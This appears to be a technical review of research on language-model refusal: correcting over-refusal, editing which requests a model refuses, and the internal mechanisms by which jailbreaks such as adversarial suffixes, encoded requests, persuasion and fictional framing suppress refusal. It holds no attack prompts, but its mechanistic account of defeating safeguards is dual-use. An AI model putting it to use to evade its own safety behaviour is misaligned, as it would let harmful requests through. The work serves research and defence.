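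ACTOR's training data included 100 harmless requests that sounded harmful, 210 ordinary requests and a set of harmful ones. Its training targets are activations, so it needs no written answers, and it updates only one layer. In Llama 2 7B, average compliance across five over-refusal benchmarks rose from 61.5% to 90.7%, while refusal of harmful requests fell from 99.6% to 99.0%. Four of the benchmarks had also supplied training prompts, but compliance still rose from 76.0% to 93.7% on the fifth, OKTest. Gemma 7B's average compliance rose much less, from 71.8% to 77.0%, and its refusal of harmful requests fell from 94.0% to 92.5%.

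Zhang and colleagues try to teach the model to handle ambiguous requests by training it on written answers. To create the prompts, one language model writes requests meant to sound dangerous but be harmless, another checks whether they are actually unsafe, and the first revises them in response. The training answers identify the safe and unsafe readings of a request, help fully with the safe one, and explain the concern about the unsafe one.

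They fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples and 1,300 of these, and compared them with models trained only on the general data. For Llama 3 8B, adding the new examples raised the score on their own over-refusal test from 57.4% to 98.8%. On OR-Bench-Hard, which other researchers made, the score rose from 44.6% to 64.7%. Scores on four tests with harmful requests stayed level or rose slightly.

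Zhang and colleagues count a cautious partial answer as a success on both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that gave only such answers could score 100% on both. The rise in score is good evidence of fewer flat refusals, but it doesn't show that users get all the help they asked for.

### What developers aim for in training

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which rewards replies that are both safe and helpful, has a similar goal. Yuan and colleagues found that, on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, GPT-5 was safer than the older o3 and its remaining failures were less severe. GPT-5 was also substantially more helpful, because it replaced many flat refusals with safe alternatives or general information. The two finished products differ in many ways besides this training, but controlled experiments had similar results.

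Safe-completion training can reduce over-refusal without clearly classifying each request as harmless or harmful. Someone editing activations has to decide whether a shopkeeper who asks about shoplifting methods should get an answer. A safe completion can describe common methods in general terms to both shopkeepers and shoplifters, but users with a good reason to need more detail don't get it.

Developers also design models to refuse requests for reasons other than danger. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, lists among its goals both preventing serious harm and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A refusal meant to protect the company may look like over-refusal to a user, even though the developer intended it. In an earlier update, OpenAI said the document should cover every reason its models refuse, and endorsed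 the freedom to explore and debate controversial topics.

### Whether fewer refusals help attackers

Any change that makes a model less cautious might also make it easier to misuse. It could answer openly harmful requests more often, or jailbreak prompts could succeed more often.

The effect on refusals of openly harmful requests depends on the method. Global removal is clearly dangerous, and so is ablating a false-refusal vector without separating it first. More selective corrections usually reduce these refusals by a few percentage points or less. Jiang and colleagues tested four other steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B, and all four increased the share of harmful requests it answered, by 0.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

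Two of the corrections also made jailbreaks succeed less often. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. For *FalseReject*, the table compares models trained without and with the paper's examples.

| Correction and model | Attack or test | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FalseReject*, Qwen2.5 7B | Optimised text added to the request | 51.5% | 45.5% |
| *FalseReject*, Qwen2.5 7B | Prefilled opening of the reply | 33.5% | 27.5% |
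| Energy function, Llama 3.1 8B | Adversarial prompts from HarmBench | 65.4% | 28.9% |
| Energy function, Llama 3.1 8B | Adversarial prompts from WildGuard's test set | 22.3% | 21.9% |

These results show that reducing over-refusal doesn't necessarily help attackers. They don't show that reducing it is harmless by itself, because both methods also train for safety. The energy function learns from harmful answers as well as mistaken refusals, and the *FalseReject* answers demonstrate withholding unsafe help. The models were also easy to attack before the correction, and many attacks still succeeded after it.

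An attacker who knows about a correction could try to exploit it, for example by presenting a harmful request as a translation if the model has become more willing to translate. Maskey and colleagues distinguish tasks with a bounded output, such as finding keywords, from open-ended ones, such as continuing a text or drafting a message. They count refusals of open-ended tasks as defensible when the text is harmful, because the model would be writing new harmful material. This distinction reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since a translation could make dangerous instructions usable to someone who couldn't read the original.

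OR-Bench-Hard labels a request for illicit trading techniques as harmless, though Dabas and colleagues acknowledge that others would forbid it. Higher compliance on such a benchmark may therefore include some answers that a stricter developer would consider unsafe.

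## Editing which requests are refused

Correcting over-refusal makes a model answer harmless requests. Selective refusal editing is broader because it can target any set of requests, chosen for any reason, and change whether the model refuses them without affecting which other requests it refuses. A hospital might want a model to answer questions about drug doses, and a newspaper might want a model to discuss political subjects that its developer trained it to avoid.

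Any such edit has to identify the requests that should be treated differently and change how the model responds to them. The task-dependent steering used to reduce over-refusal already works this way. Selective editing is harder when the target requests closely resemble others that the model should still refuse.

### Three sets of requests

Researchers need three sets of prompts to test a selective edit: the edit set *E*, a set *O* of harmless requests that the edit should not affect, and a set *H* of harmful requests that the model must still refuse. In the notation of the earlier definition, a good edit has a large Δ on *E*, a Δ near zero on *H*, and a small *D* on both *O* and *H*.

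A test that leaves out *H* can miss a serious failure. Hinkley and Najafirad trained edits for two Qwen2.5 models, with and without an objective to preserve behaviour on *H*. The table shows the average of the verdicts from two judge models.

| Model | Training protects *H* | Edit set not refused | Harmless replies preserved | *H* refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Yes | 93.2% | 97.6% | 80.6% |
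| Qwen2.5 1.5B | No | 94.8% | 97.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 75.1% | 99.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 79.9% | 99.2% | 30.6% |

The unprotected versions do slightly better on the edit set and the harmless set, but they refuse less than a third of the other harmful requests, a problem that appears only in the last column.

### Residual Paving

The method behind these edits, Residual Paving, leaves the model's weights unchanged and attaches a router and an editor. The router reads the activations in the early layers and computes a gate *g*(*x*) between 0 and 1 for the whole prompt. The editor consists of three small networks $e_k$, which compute corrections to the activations in later layers. The router also sets the weight $w_k$ of each network, so the corrected activation is

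$$h'=h+s\,g(x)\sum_{k=1}^{3}w_k(x)\,e_k(h)$$

where *s* is a fixed strength. If the router's score falls below a threshold, the gate is zero and the model runs as usual. Unlike a steering vector, the correction depends on both the prompt and the current activation.

Training starts with the router, which learns to separate edit requests from the other two sets. The editor then learns to move the model away from refusal and towards a target reply on the edit set, with a penalty for changing next-token probabilities on the other sets. Finally, Hinkley and Najafirad freeze the editor and recalibrate the gate.

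The target reply is a safe reframing, not harmful help. It redirects the request to general safety information or a harmless alternative.

In the main experiment, on Gemma 3 4B, the edit set consisted of requests the model refused from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests. The test used 500 edit requests, 500 harmless requests from Alpaca and 98 other harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Version of the model | Edit requests refused | Other harmful requests refused |
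|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.6% | 81.6% |
| Residual Paving with its own router | 4.0% | 65.3% |
| Residual Paving with a perfect router | 0.2% | 81.6% |

The edit works very well on its targets but weakens refusals it should preserve. The size of that loss is uncertain because the set of harmful requests is small. The 95% intervals for the refusal rate on that set are 72.8% to 88.1% before the edit and 55.4% to 74.0% after it.

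Hinkley and Najafirad also tried steering with a single fixed direction, at strengths chosen to protect the other two sets. In a smaller test, the original model refused every edit request, and with two versions of this steering it still refused 86.8% and 78.9% of them. Adding a gate that perfectly recognized which requests to edit did not help at the same strengths, so the fixed directions were too weak an edit. The trained editor used three networks, but one did about as well.

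### Separating recognition from editing

The last row of the table comes from an oracle-routing test, in which Hinkley and Najafirad kept the trained editor and replaced only the gate, setting it to 1 for every edit request and 0 for everything else. The test requires knowing which set each prompt belongs to, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a practical method.

With a perfect gate, refusals fell from 20 of the 500 edit requests to 1. The editor therefore works when the gate is right, and nearly all of the 20 refusals happened because the gate failed to recognize the request as one to edit.

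The recovery to 81.6% on the harmful set is less informative than it looks, because a perfect gate stays closed there and leaves the model unedited. The figure Hinkley and Najafirad report is therefore the original model's. The test also doesn't show whether the editor is harmless when the gate opens on the wrong request.

Refusals on the 98 harmful requests fell from 80 to 64, and recognition errors may not be the only cause. With the gate closed, the software that runs the edited model produced 75 refusals, compared with 80 from the software used for the original, so this difference may explain up to five of the 16 lost refusals. In a diagnostic run with an extra safeguard, the gate opened on 94.7% of edit requests, 2.6% of harmless ones and 7.9% of harmful ones. At 7.9%, it would open on about eight of the 98 harmful requests, too few to account for 16 lost refusals.

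The pattern held in five other models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, though the tests were much smaller. With Residual Paving, these models still refused between 5% and 16% of edit requests, and a perfect gate reduced this to zero in all five. Llama 3.2 1B had the worst router. Its preservation score on harmless requests was only 57.2%, so the edit substantially changed ordinary answers.

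Recognition was difficult partly because of the training data. The router trained on 1,000 edit requests, 1,000 harmless requests and only 192 requests from the harmful set. Most of the edit requests were harmful too, and no subject or purpose set them apart from the HarmBench requests. The router may have learned differences in style between the benchmarks, which would be useless outside the experiment. Hinkley and Najafirad tried to check this by drawing all three sets from XSTest, but only two prompts qualified for the edit set.

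For some models, the new replies may also be unsafe. In the Qwen2.5 runs, the judges labelled between 53% and 91% of replies to edit requests as harmful, depending on the model, the training and the judge, so many replies were evidently not the safe reframings that the method aims for.

### Steering under a condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, divide the problem in the same way but use two vectors in place of trained networks. A condition vector *c* represents a type of request, and a behaviour vector *v* promotes refusal. The method adds *v* only when the activation is sufficiently aligned with *c*:

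$$h'=\begin{cases}h+\alpha v & \text{if }\cos(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h)>\theta\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of *h* that lies along *c*, α is the strength and θ is a threshold. As a made-up example, let *c* = (1, 0) and θ = 0.5. The activation (3, 4) has the projection (3, 0) and a cosine of 0.6, so the method steers it. The activation (1, 4) has a cosine of about 0.24, so it stays the same.

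The main use was to add refusals. In a test with 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests, a Qwen 1.5 model's refusal rate rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on the harmful requests and from 0% to 2.2% on the harmless ones. Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on the harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% on the harmless ones. Adding the same behaviour vector without a condition raised refusal on both kinds of request.

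Subtracting *v* instead stops the model from refusing a chosen category of request. Lee and colleagues built condition vectors for sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice, and combined them into rules, such as refusing any request that matches either of two categories. When a rule removed some refusals and added others, the two changes tended to interfere with each other, making the added refusals less effective.

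This method also depends on how distinct the categories are. Reversing the condition makes a model refuse everything outside one subject, which could limit a health assistant to health questions. The restriction worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, because hate speech differs more in meaning from the other categories. The strong results on harmful requests also come from a relatively easy comparison between benchmark requests for harm and everyday Alpaca tasks. Residual Paving, by contrast, had to distinguish one group of harmful requests from another.

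### The null-space constraint

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, criticise conditional steering for relying on hand-designed conditions with little theory behind them. Their method has no separate gate. It computes a correction from each activation using a matrix *A*:

$$h'=h+\lambda A h$$

The matrix *A* should make *Ah* close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector *r* for harmful ones, where *h* is the model's activation. To keep *Ah* near zero for harmless requests, the method uses the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions perpendicular to all of them.

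Suppose activations have three entries and can be drawn as arrows from the corner of a room. The arrows for harmless requests, such as (3, 1, 0) and (1, 4, 0), lie on the floor. The vertical direction is perpendicular to all of them, so it is their null space. The arrow for a harmful request, (2, 2, 2), rises above the floor. If the correction is half the arrow's height times *r*, it is *r* for the harmful request and zero for the harmless ones. Increasing λ pushes the harmful request further towards refusal without moving the harmless ones.

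AlphaSteer uses activations from many harmless prompts to find the subspace they occupy. Its steering matrix maps that subspace to nearly zero, and the rest of the matrix is fitted by least squares. Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with the separated false-refusal vector that Wang and colleagues had used to reduce over-refusal. That vector shifted harmless activations considerably, while AlphaSteer barely moved them.

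The constraint doesn't remove the problem of distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. It protects requests whose activations resemble those of the harmless sample, so an unusual harmless request could differ enough to trigger a refusal, while a harmful request with activations like the sample's would receive no correction. The protection is also approximate, because real activations vary at least slightly in most directions.

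AlphaSteer adds refusals. Using the same idea to remove a chosen set of refusals would be harder, because the matrix would have to leave both harmless requests and other harmful requests unaffected. In the room example, protecting (2, 2, 2) as well as the two arrows on the floor uses up all three dimensions, so no direction remains for the edit. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, which leaves more directions, but fewer of them are useful when the requests being edited resemble the protected ones.

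A theoretical basis does not guarantee better results either. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) presents a competing method that uses a single gate value for each token, so researchers can see which tokens triggered the steering. In the paper's own comparison on three models, this method achieved a better trade-off than AlphaSteer, whose performance fell most on Qwen2.5 7B.

### Moving the boundary by training

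A developer can also build recognition into the weights. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) compares harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic to find the components most involved in refusing, about 5% of the eligible parameters. It fine-tunes those parameters towards refusal in one copy of the model and towards compliance in another, then adds a multiple of the difference between the two copies to the original model. The edited model has ordinary weights and needs no gate while it runs.

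In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, propaganda and targeted persuasion, but to answer factual questions about the same political topics. They used a form of self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own responses. They instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse each harmful prompt, kept the replies that WildGuard classified as refusals, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. One attempt per prompt left 19.88% of the prompts without a usable refusal, but repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced this to 0.20%.

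Training on these refusals alone made the model far too cautious, and it learned to refuse much more than political manipulation. Refusal of harmful political requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and unsafe replies on three general safety benchmarks fell from an average of 26.26% to 0.14%. But refusal of the safe prompts in XSTest also rose, from 2% to 74%.

To make the boundary more precise, López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of prompts on the same subject, one asking for something harmful and the other for something legitimate. They added about 5,000 of the legitimate prompts to the training data and penalized departures from the original model's predictions on them. In a separate comparison, they tested both sides of the boundary on 1,539 new pairs.

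| Training data | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 32.94% | 91.88% |
| Refusals and legitimate counterparts | 4.16% | 87.72% |

The legitimate examples reduced over-refusal by 28.8 points but also reduced justified refusal by 4.2 points, a suppression ratio of about 6.9. This is strong evidence that examples close to the boundary help, and the test is demanding because subject matter alone can't separate the pairs. However, the evidence covers one topic and mainly one model. WildGuard both filtered the training refusals and scored the tests, so any systematic errors it makes could affect both.

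### Telling censorship from safety

Political refusals are the main practical case for selective editing, because many people consider them illegitimate while still wanting models to refuse dangerous requests. To edit them, researchers must first separate refusals caused by political sensitivity from those caused by possible harm. Many prompts, such as a request for help organising an illegal protest, involve both.

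To separate the two, Yadav and colleagues compared how often models refused political prompts and neutral questions about the same topics. Their 3,600 prompts came from tweets removed or withheld in five countries and from prompts about China rewritten for six countries. Llama 3.3 70B refused 32.5% of the political prompts and 0.9% of the neutral questions, while GPT-4o refused 37.4% and 7.0%. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 25.8% and 11.8%, so its refusal rate was still nearly half as high when it was asked for nothing harmful.

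Refusals that remain after the question is changed are reasonable evidence of censorship, but those that disappear are harder to interpret because the new question removes any harmful purpose along with the political detail. Failed replies also complicate the comparison. The 26.7% censorship rate that Yadav and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B excludes the 87% of its replies to the topic questions that were irrelevant or nonsensical.

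Their other approach, erasing the concept of politics from the activations, cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusals of the original prompts from 63.1% to 14.9%. This shows that the erased directions affected the refusals, and suggests that political content did too. Erasure made the filter model Llama Guard 3 stop working entirely, so an edit aimed at one concept can cause general damage.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses a cleaner comparison, changing only the political target of a request. If a model will help criticise one government but not another, the harmfulness of the request cannot easily explain the difference. The study also found that Chinese models often avoid political requests without explicitly refusing, which a count of refusals would miss. In Chinese, 23% of their political answers deflected the request, for instance by sending the user to official channels, compared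 with 2% in English.

### Removing political refusals

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tried to remove political refusals from Chinese models without weakening safety. Their main model often answered with official positions instead of declining, so they instructed the language model acting as judge to count state-aligned narratives, deflection and omission as refusals. This measure is broader than refusal as defined here, and a fall in it may partly reflect changes in the content of the models' answers.

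Their method adds one set of steering vectors to every request, with no router or condition. Any selectivity has to come from the direction of the vectors. They start with the difference in means *d* between refused and answered prompts, then adjust it using the covariance matrix Σ of the answered prompts:

$$v\propto(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}d$$

This gives less weight to directions in which ordinary answers vary a lot, while λ keeps the calculation stable. Suppose *d* = (2, 2), and answered prompts have a variance of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Ignoring λ, the adjusted vector is proportional to (0.22, 2), so it points almost entirely along the second axis. The best version also gave more weight to prompts that the judge classified more confidently.

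| Model | Political prompts refused, before and after | JailbreakBench requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B, reasoning | 92.4% → 23.8% | 99% → 99% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.5% → 34.7% | 98% → 78% |
| Qwen3 4B, no reasoning | 89.1% → 32.7% | 99% → 55% |

Political refusals fell by 69 points in the 80B model, with no measured loss of safety. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that larger models represent different kinds of refusal more separately, which would explain why the smaller models lost safety refusals. They tested only three models, one of which was a mixture of experts, so they couldn't isolate the effect of size.

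The result also depended on the choice of vector and training set. With seven other combinations, the 80B model refused 81% to 92% of the JailbreakBench requests. Even the best combination lowered the model's score on engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%. Most of the 100 JailbreakBench requests also concern subjects far from the political boundary. García-Ferrero and colleagues had considered a political refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable, because some of the prompts could incite insurrection. The model's rate was 23.8%, so it may have answered some requests that it should have refused.

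Reversing the vectors made the same model refuse more political questions. Refusal of these questions rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on general requests, and to 72% with a modest effect on them. Pushing the rate towards 100% made the model refuse most general requests too.

### Who should set the boundary

Selective editing lets whoever runs a model override its developer's decisions about what to refuse. One argument for this is that harm depends on context. Lee and colleagues give the example of medical advice, which may be inappropriate in one product and essential in another. A developer's decisions may also reflect the laws and politics of its own country, which don't obviously apply to users elsewhere. García-Ferrero and colleagues argue that removing political refusals doesn't impose an ideology, because the model then answers from what it already learned.

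That last claim is too strong. Someone must decide which answers count as censorship, and a judge that treats state-aligned answers as refusals applies a political judgement, even if many people would agree with it. García-Ferrero and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people may object to the work. They did not test whether the new answers were accurate, and a model trained on one-sided sources could give one-sided answers after the edit.

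The opposite worry is that operators will use the same control to silence legitimate discussion. *Refusal Steering* and *Safety for Whom?* both come from the company Multiverse Computing and share two authors, yet one describes removing political refusals and the other describes adding them. López-Ávila and colleagues call the decision about which requests to refuse a normative choice, and argue that operators should be open about it and accountable for it. Too little refusal can enable manipulation, and too much can keep people from information they need as citizens.

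None of these methods can determine whether an edit set is legitimate. Residual Paving learns to recognise whatever requests its operator labels for editing, so Hinkley and Najafirad leave judging legitimacy to policies outside the system. They also recommend restricting the training software to approved research. This restriction would limit who can easily make these edits, but it wouldn't settle whether a developer, an operator, a government or the public should decide what a model refuses.

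## How jailbreak prompts differ from changes to the model

Unlike the methods described so far, a jailbreak prompt changes the model's input rather than the model itself. Studies of activations suggest that the two approaches sometimes have similar effects inside the model.

### Why prompts can defeat safety training

Wei and colleagues offered two explanations in 2023 for why jailbreak prompts work, and researchers still use both. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but a prompt can make them conflict by attaching a harmless-looking instruction to a harmful request, so that the model can't easily follow the instruction and still refuse. Training penalises a model for ignoring harmless instructions, so it tends to follow this one. Once the reply has opened cooperatively, a refusal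 would be an unlikely continuation, and the model usually goes on to comply.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, in which pretraining covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, a model may learn from the web to read encoded text, but its safety training may contain no encoded requests. Such a model can understand and answer a harmful request in encoded form, but it was not trained to refuse requests in that form.

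Wei and colleagues designed attacks from these explanations and tested them on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests based on the developers' own safety tests and 317 more that both models refused when asked directly. The new attacks succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% of the requests overall. Any reply on the subject of the request counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

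Small changes to the attacks give better support for the explanations. One attack asked the model to begin its reply cooperatively, and it stopped eliciting harmful answers when the researchers asked for a plain greeting instead. In attacks that used encoded text, encoding the request mattered more than asking for an encoded reply, but doing both worked best.

Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, which does not depend on the model's size. Mismatched generalisation could get worse, because a larger model learns more skills in pretraining that safety training then has to cover. They conclude that safeguards should be as capable as the model they protect, since a simple filter can't screen a request that only the model can decode.

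### What an adversarial suffix changes

An adversarial suffix is a string of tokens, usually meaningless to a person, that an attacker adds to the end of a request. Arditi and colleagues studied the effect of one such suffix on Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. For each run, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token before the reply.

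Similarity to the refusal direction was high for the unchanged requests and stayed high with random suffixes, so adding text to a prompt doesn't by itself reduce it. With the adversarial suffix, the similarity fell to about the level of ordinary harmless requests.

Arditi and colleagues then looked at the eight attention heads that add most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended more to the suffix and added much less along the refusal direction. For example, suppose a head picks up 5 units along that direction from the request and none from the suffix. If 80% of its attention goes to the request, it adds 4 units. If the suffix reduces that share to 20%, it adds only 1 unit, although the request and the model's weights have not changed.

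This account of how meaningless text can prevent a refusal is plausible, but it is based on one suffix and one small model. It also doesn't show that restoring the heads' attention to the request would bring the refusal back.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A jailbreak prompt could prevent refusal by making a request look harmless to the model, or by suppressing refusal of a request that the model's activations still represent as harmful. Zhao and colleagues could distinguish the two because they had found that activations cluster by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the chat template. In Llama 2 7B, the difference-in-means directions they computed at these two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

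One experiment tested whether the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things by adding a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to reply with one word for yes and another for no. For a harmless request the right answer is no, which is also how a refusal might begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to yes, but adding the refusal direction generally left it at no. The harmfulness direction therefore affects the model's judgement of the request, while the refusal direction mainly affects whether the reply sounds like a refusal.

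They then scored jailbreak prompts on both signals. For an activation *h* at layer *l*, the harmfulness score is

$$s^{(l)}(h)=\cos\big(h,\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h,\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

averaged over all layers, where each μ is the mean activation of one group of requests. A positive score means that the activation is closer to the harmful group. The refusal score works the same way, with refused and answered requests as the groups.

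Adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally made the refusal score negative, but the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Rewriting a request persuasively sometimes made the harmfulness score negative. These results help resolve a disagreement in earlier work. Arditi and colleagues found that a suffix suppresses the refusal direction, while another study they cite found that suffixes barely change the representation of harmfulness. Both findings can be true if the studies measured different signals.

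The type of attack does not fully determine which signal changes. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score as a detector and tested it on prompts that had successfully jailbroken each model. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that it flagged as harmful.

| Model | Adversarial suffix | Persuasion | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 | 41.6 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100 |
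| Qwen2 7B | 100 | 75.0 | 53.5 |

In Llama 2, most persuasive prompts scored as harmless. In Qwen2, most of them still scored as harmful, but nearly half of the templates did not. The same attack can therefore hide the harm in one model and only block the refusal in another.

Changes to a model can also leave the harmfulness signal intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests hardly changed. A high harmfulness score alongside a harmful answer can therefore occur with either a jailbreak prompt or a changed model.

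Refusal may be easy to disrupt because it depends on little of what a model represents about a request. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 7B by copying parts of the activations from one request into the other in 42 matched pairs. Copying more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about that of a single harm direction. About three-quarters of what influenced refusal lay outside the moral content. A prompt that disturbs one narrow harm cue could therefore stop a refusal without changing the model's wider moral assessment. This may not apply to every model, since refusal in Llama 3.1 8B depended on broader moral content.

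### Whether different attacks work in the same way

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, present evidence for a partly shared mechanism. They tested 26 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful requests, mainly using four older models that are easy to jailbreak. For each effective type, they computed a jailbreak vector by subtracting the mean activation on plain requests from the mean activation on the same requests with the jailbreak.

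The vectors for different types of attack pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66. Subtracting one type's vector while the model ran also stopped most attacks of other types. To see how much of this was due to harmfulness, Ball and colleagues removed the component along a harmfulness direction from each vector and repeated the test. The table shows how many previously successful attacks, on average, still worked.

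| Model | Jailbreak vectors subtracted | Vectors without the harmfulness component | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 58% | 80% |

In every model except MPT, the vectors lost much of their effect without the harmfulness component. They still stopped more attacks than a random vector did, so harmfulness isn't the only thing they have in common.

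Effective jailbreaks also lowered the harmfulness measured at the end of the request in most of the models, but a larger drop did not mean a more successful attack. Putting requests into poems caused one of the largest drops but worked on only 30% of requests in Qwen, while a role-play prompt that caused a smaller drop worked on about 96%.

The harmfulness direction that Ball and colleagues measured may partly represent refusal. They checked it by showing that adding it makes a model refuse harmless questions, but adding a refusal direction would do the same. When they averaged activations over the whole request instead of using its last token, jailbreaks reduced measured harmfulness by less in every model except MPT. Their result is good evidence that jailbreaks weaken something connected with refusal, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks make requests seem less harmful.

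Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue that no single mechanism explains why jailbreak prompts work. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict, from the activation at the last prompt token, whether an attempt would succeed. Some probes were linear and used a weighted sum of the activation's entries. Others were small neural networks, which can also detect combinations of features. For instance, only a network could learn a rule that an attack works when exactly one of two features is present.

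The best probes were at least 70% accurate on attack methods from the training data in every model, and over 80% accurate in three of the five. Kirch and colleagues then left one method out of the training data at a time and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy was 41% to 64% in four models and 74% to 79% in the fifth, Ministral 8B. Guessing would give 50%. Neural probes did not consistently generalise to new methods better than linear ones, so the features that predict success seem to vary between attacks for both kinds of probe.

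The evidence for non-linear features comes mainly from interventions. Kirch and colleagues used the probes to adjust activations while the models processed 100 plain harmful requests. On average, compliance rose from 21% to 28% with the linear probes and to 41% with one type of neural probe. However, they tried more settings for the neural probes, which may explain part of the difference.

Ball and colleagues show that pushing activations back towards refusal stops many kinds of attack. This would happen if all attacks weakened the same final signal, even in different ways. Kirch and colleagues show that the features that predict success for one kind of attack often don't predict it for another. The most likely explanation for both results is that different prompts affect different features early on, and many of these influence a partly shared refusal signal.

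### Safety features that fail to activate

Most jailbreak studies examine the features that are active on a prompt, but Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, examine the inactive ones. They use transcoders, sparse networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Like sparse autoencoders, transcoders have many features, about 99% of which are inactive on any one prompt. A feature may be inactive because nothing in the prompt activates it or because other features suppress it.

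For a feature *f* and prompt *P*, Swain and Dutta measure how strongly other features hold it down as

$$\gamma_f(P)=\sum_{s\in S}|w_{s\to f}|\,\bar a_s(P)$$

where *S* is the set of active features with a negative connection to *f*, *w* is the strength of the connection, and $\bar a_s$ is the average activation of feature *s*. Suppose two features have connections of −0.5 and −0.2 to a safety feature, and activations of 4 and 10. Then γ is 2 + 2 = 4. If a fictional setting in the prompt raises the first activation to 12, γ doubles to 8, and the safety feature may stop responding to a request that would otherwise activate it.

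Researchers first identified features that refusal depends on by switching off 50 candidates in each of five models. In each model, between 78% and 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer when switched off, and the most important one did so for 82.5% of the prompts tested. They then used an automated attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a refused request, asking for the same thing in a different setting, until the target model answers it.

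Swain and Dutta report results for 30 of these safety features across three chat models. The jailbreak lowered the activation of 20 features, and other features suppressed 19 of those 20 more strongly. In the clearest case, in Qwen3 1.7B, suppression quadrupled and the feature's activation fell by 80%. The other 10 features became more active, including the one in Gemma 3 4B that refusal depended on most.

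Some of the drop may come from the choice of prompts. For each feature, the starting prompts were the refused ones on which it was most active, so almost any rewriting would tend to lower its activation. Comparing the successful rewrites with ones that failed to produce an answer would show how much of the change is specific to successful attacks.

Swain and Dutta found support for their explanation by amplifying the features that suppress a safety feature while keeping the prompt fixed. Amplifying them to eight times their usual strength reduced the safety feature's activation by 42% on average and turned 29% of refusals into harmful answers. Amplifying random features from the same layers turned only 5% of refusals into answers. Weakening the suppressing features or restoring one safety feature on a jailbreak prompt seldom brought refusal back, so refusal probably depends on several such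 features at once.

### The effect of a multiple-choice format

Ordinary formatting can also suppress refusal. WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, instructs the model to answer with a single letter, and this suppresses refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* attributes the effect to that instruction rather than the answer options, because the model's estimated refusal probability stayed high when the options were given without the instruction. When a sentence told the model that the question was multiple choice, the probability was between 0.34 and 0.52.

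The estimate is the probability that the reply begins with "I", the first word of 99.5% of the model's refusals. Any instruction to reply with a letter would lower that probability, so a drop is weak evidence on its own about what happens inside the model. The model's activations provide stronger evidence. For questions that the model usually refused when they had no answer options, the activations' cosine similarity with the refusal direction was about 0.11 to 0.12 in that open form. In multiple-choice form, it was about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. The probability of the correct letter also rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, whereas a refusal of the open question built up gradually from about layer 11.

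Qwen3-8B behaved similarly when given the letter instruction, but the difference in its activations was small and based on few refused questions. The evidence about the mechanism therefore comes mainly from one model.

Multiple-choice hazard tests are useful for estimating how much hazardous knowledge a model has, because refusals barely affect the score. Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice questions that it usually refused in open form about as accurately as those it never refused. The score is poor evidence of how the model would respond to an ordinary request.

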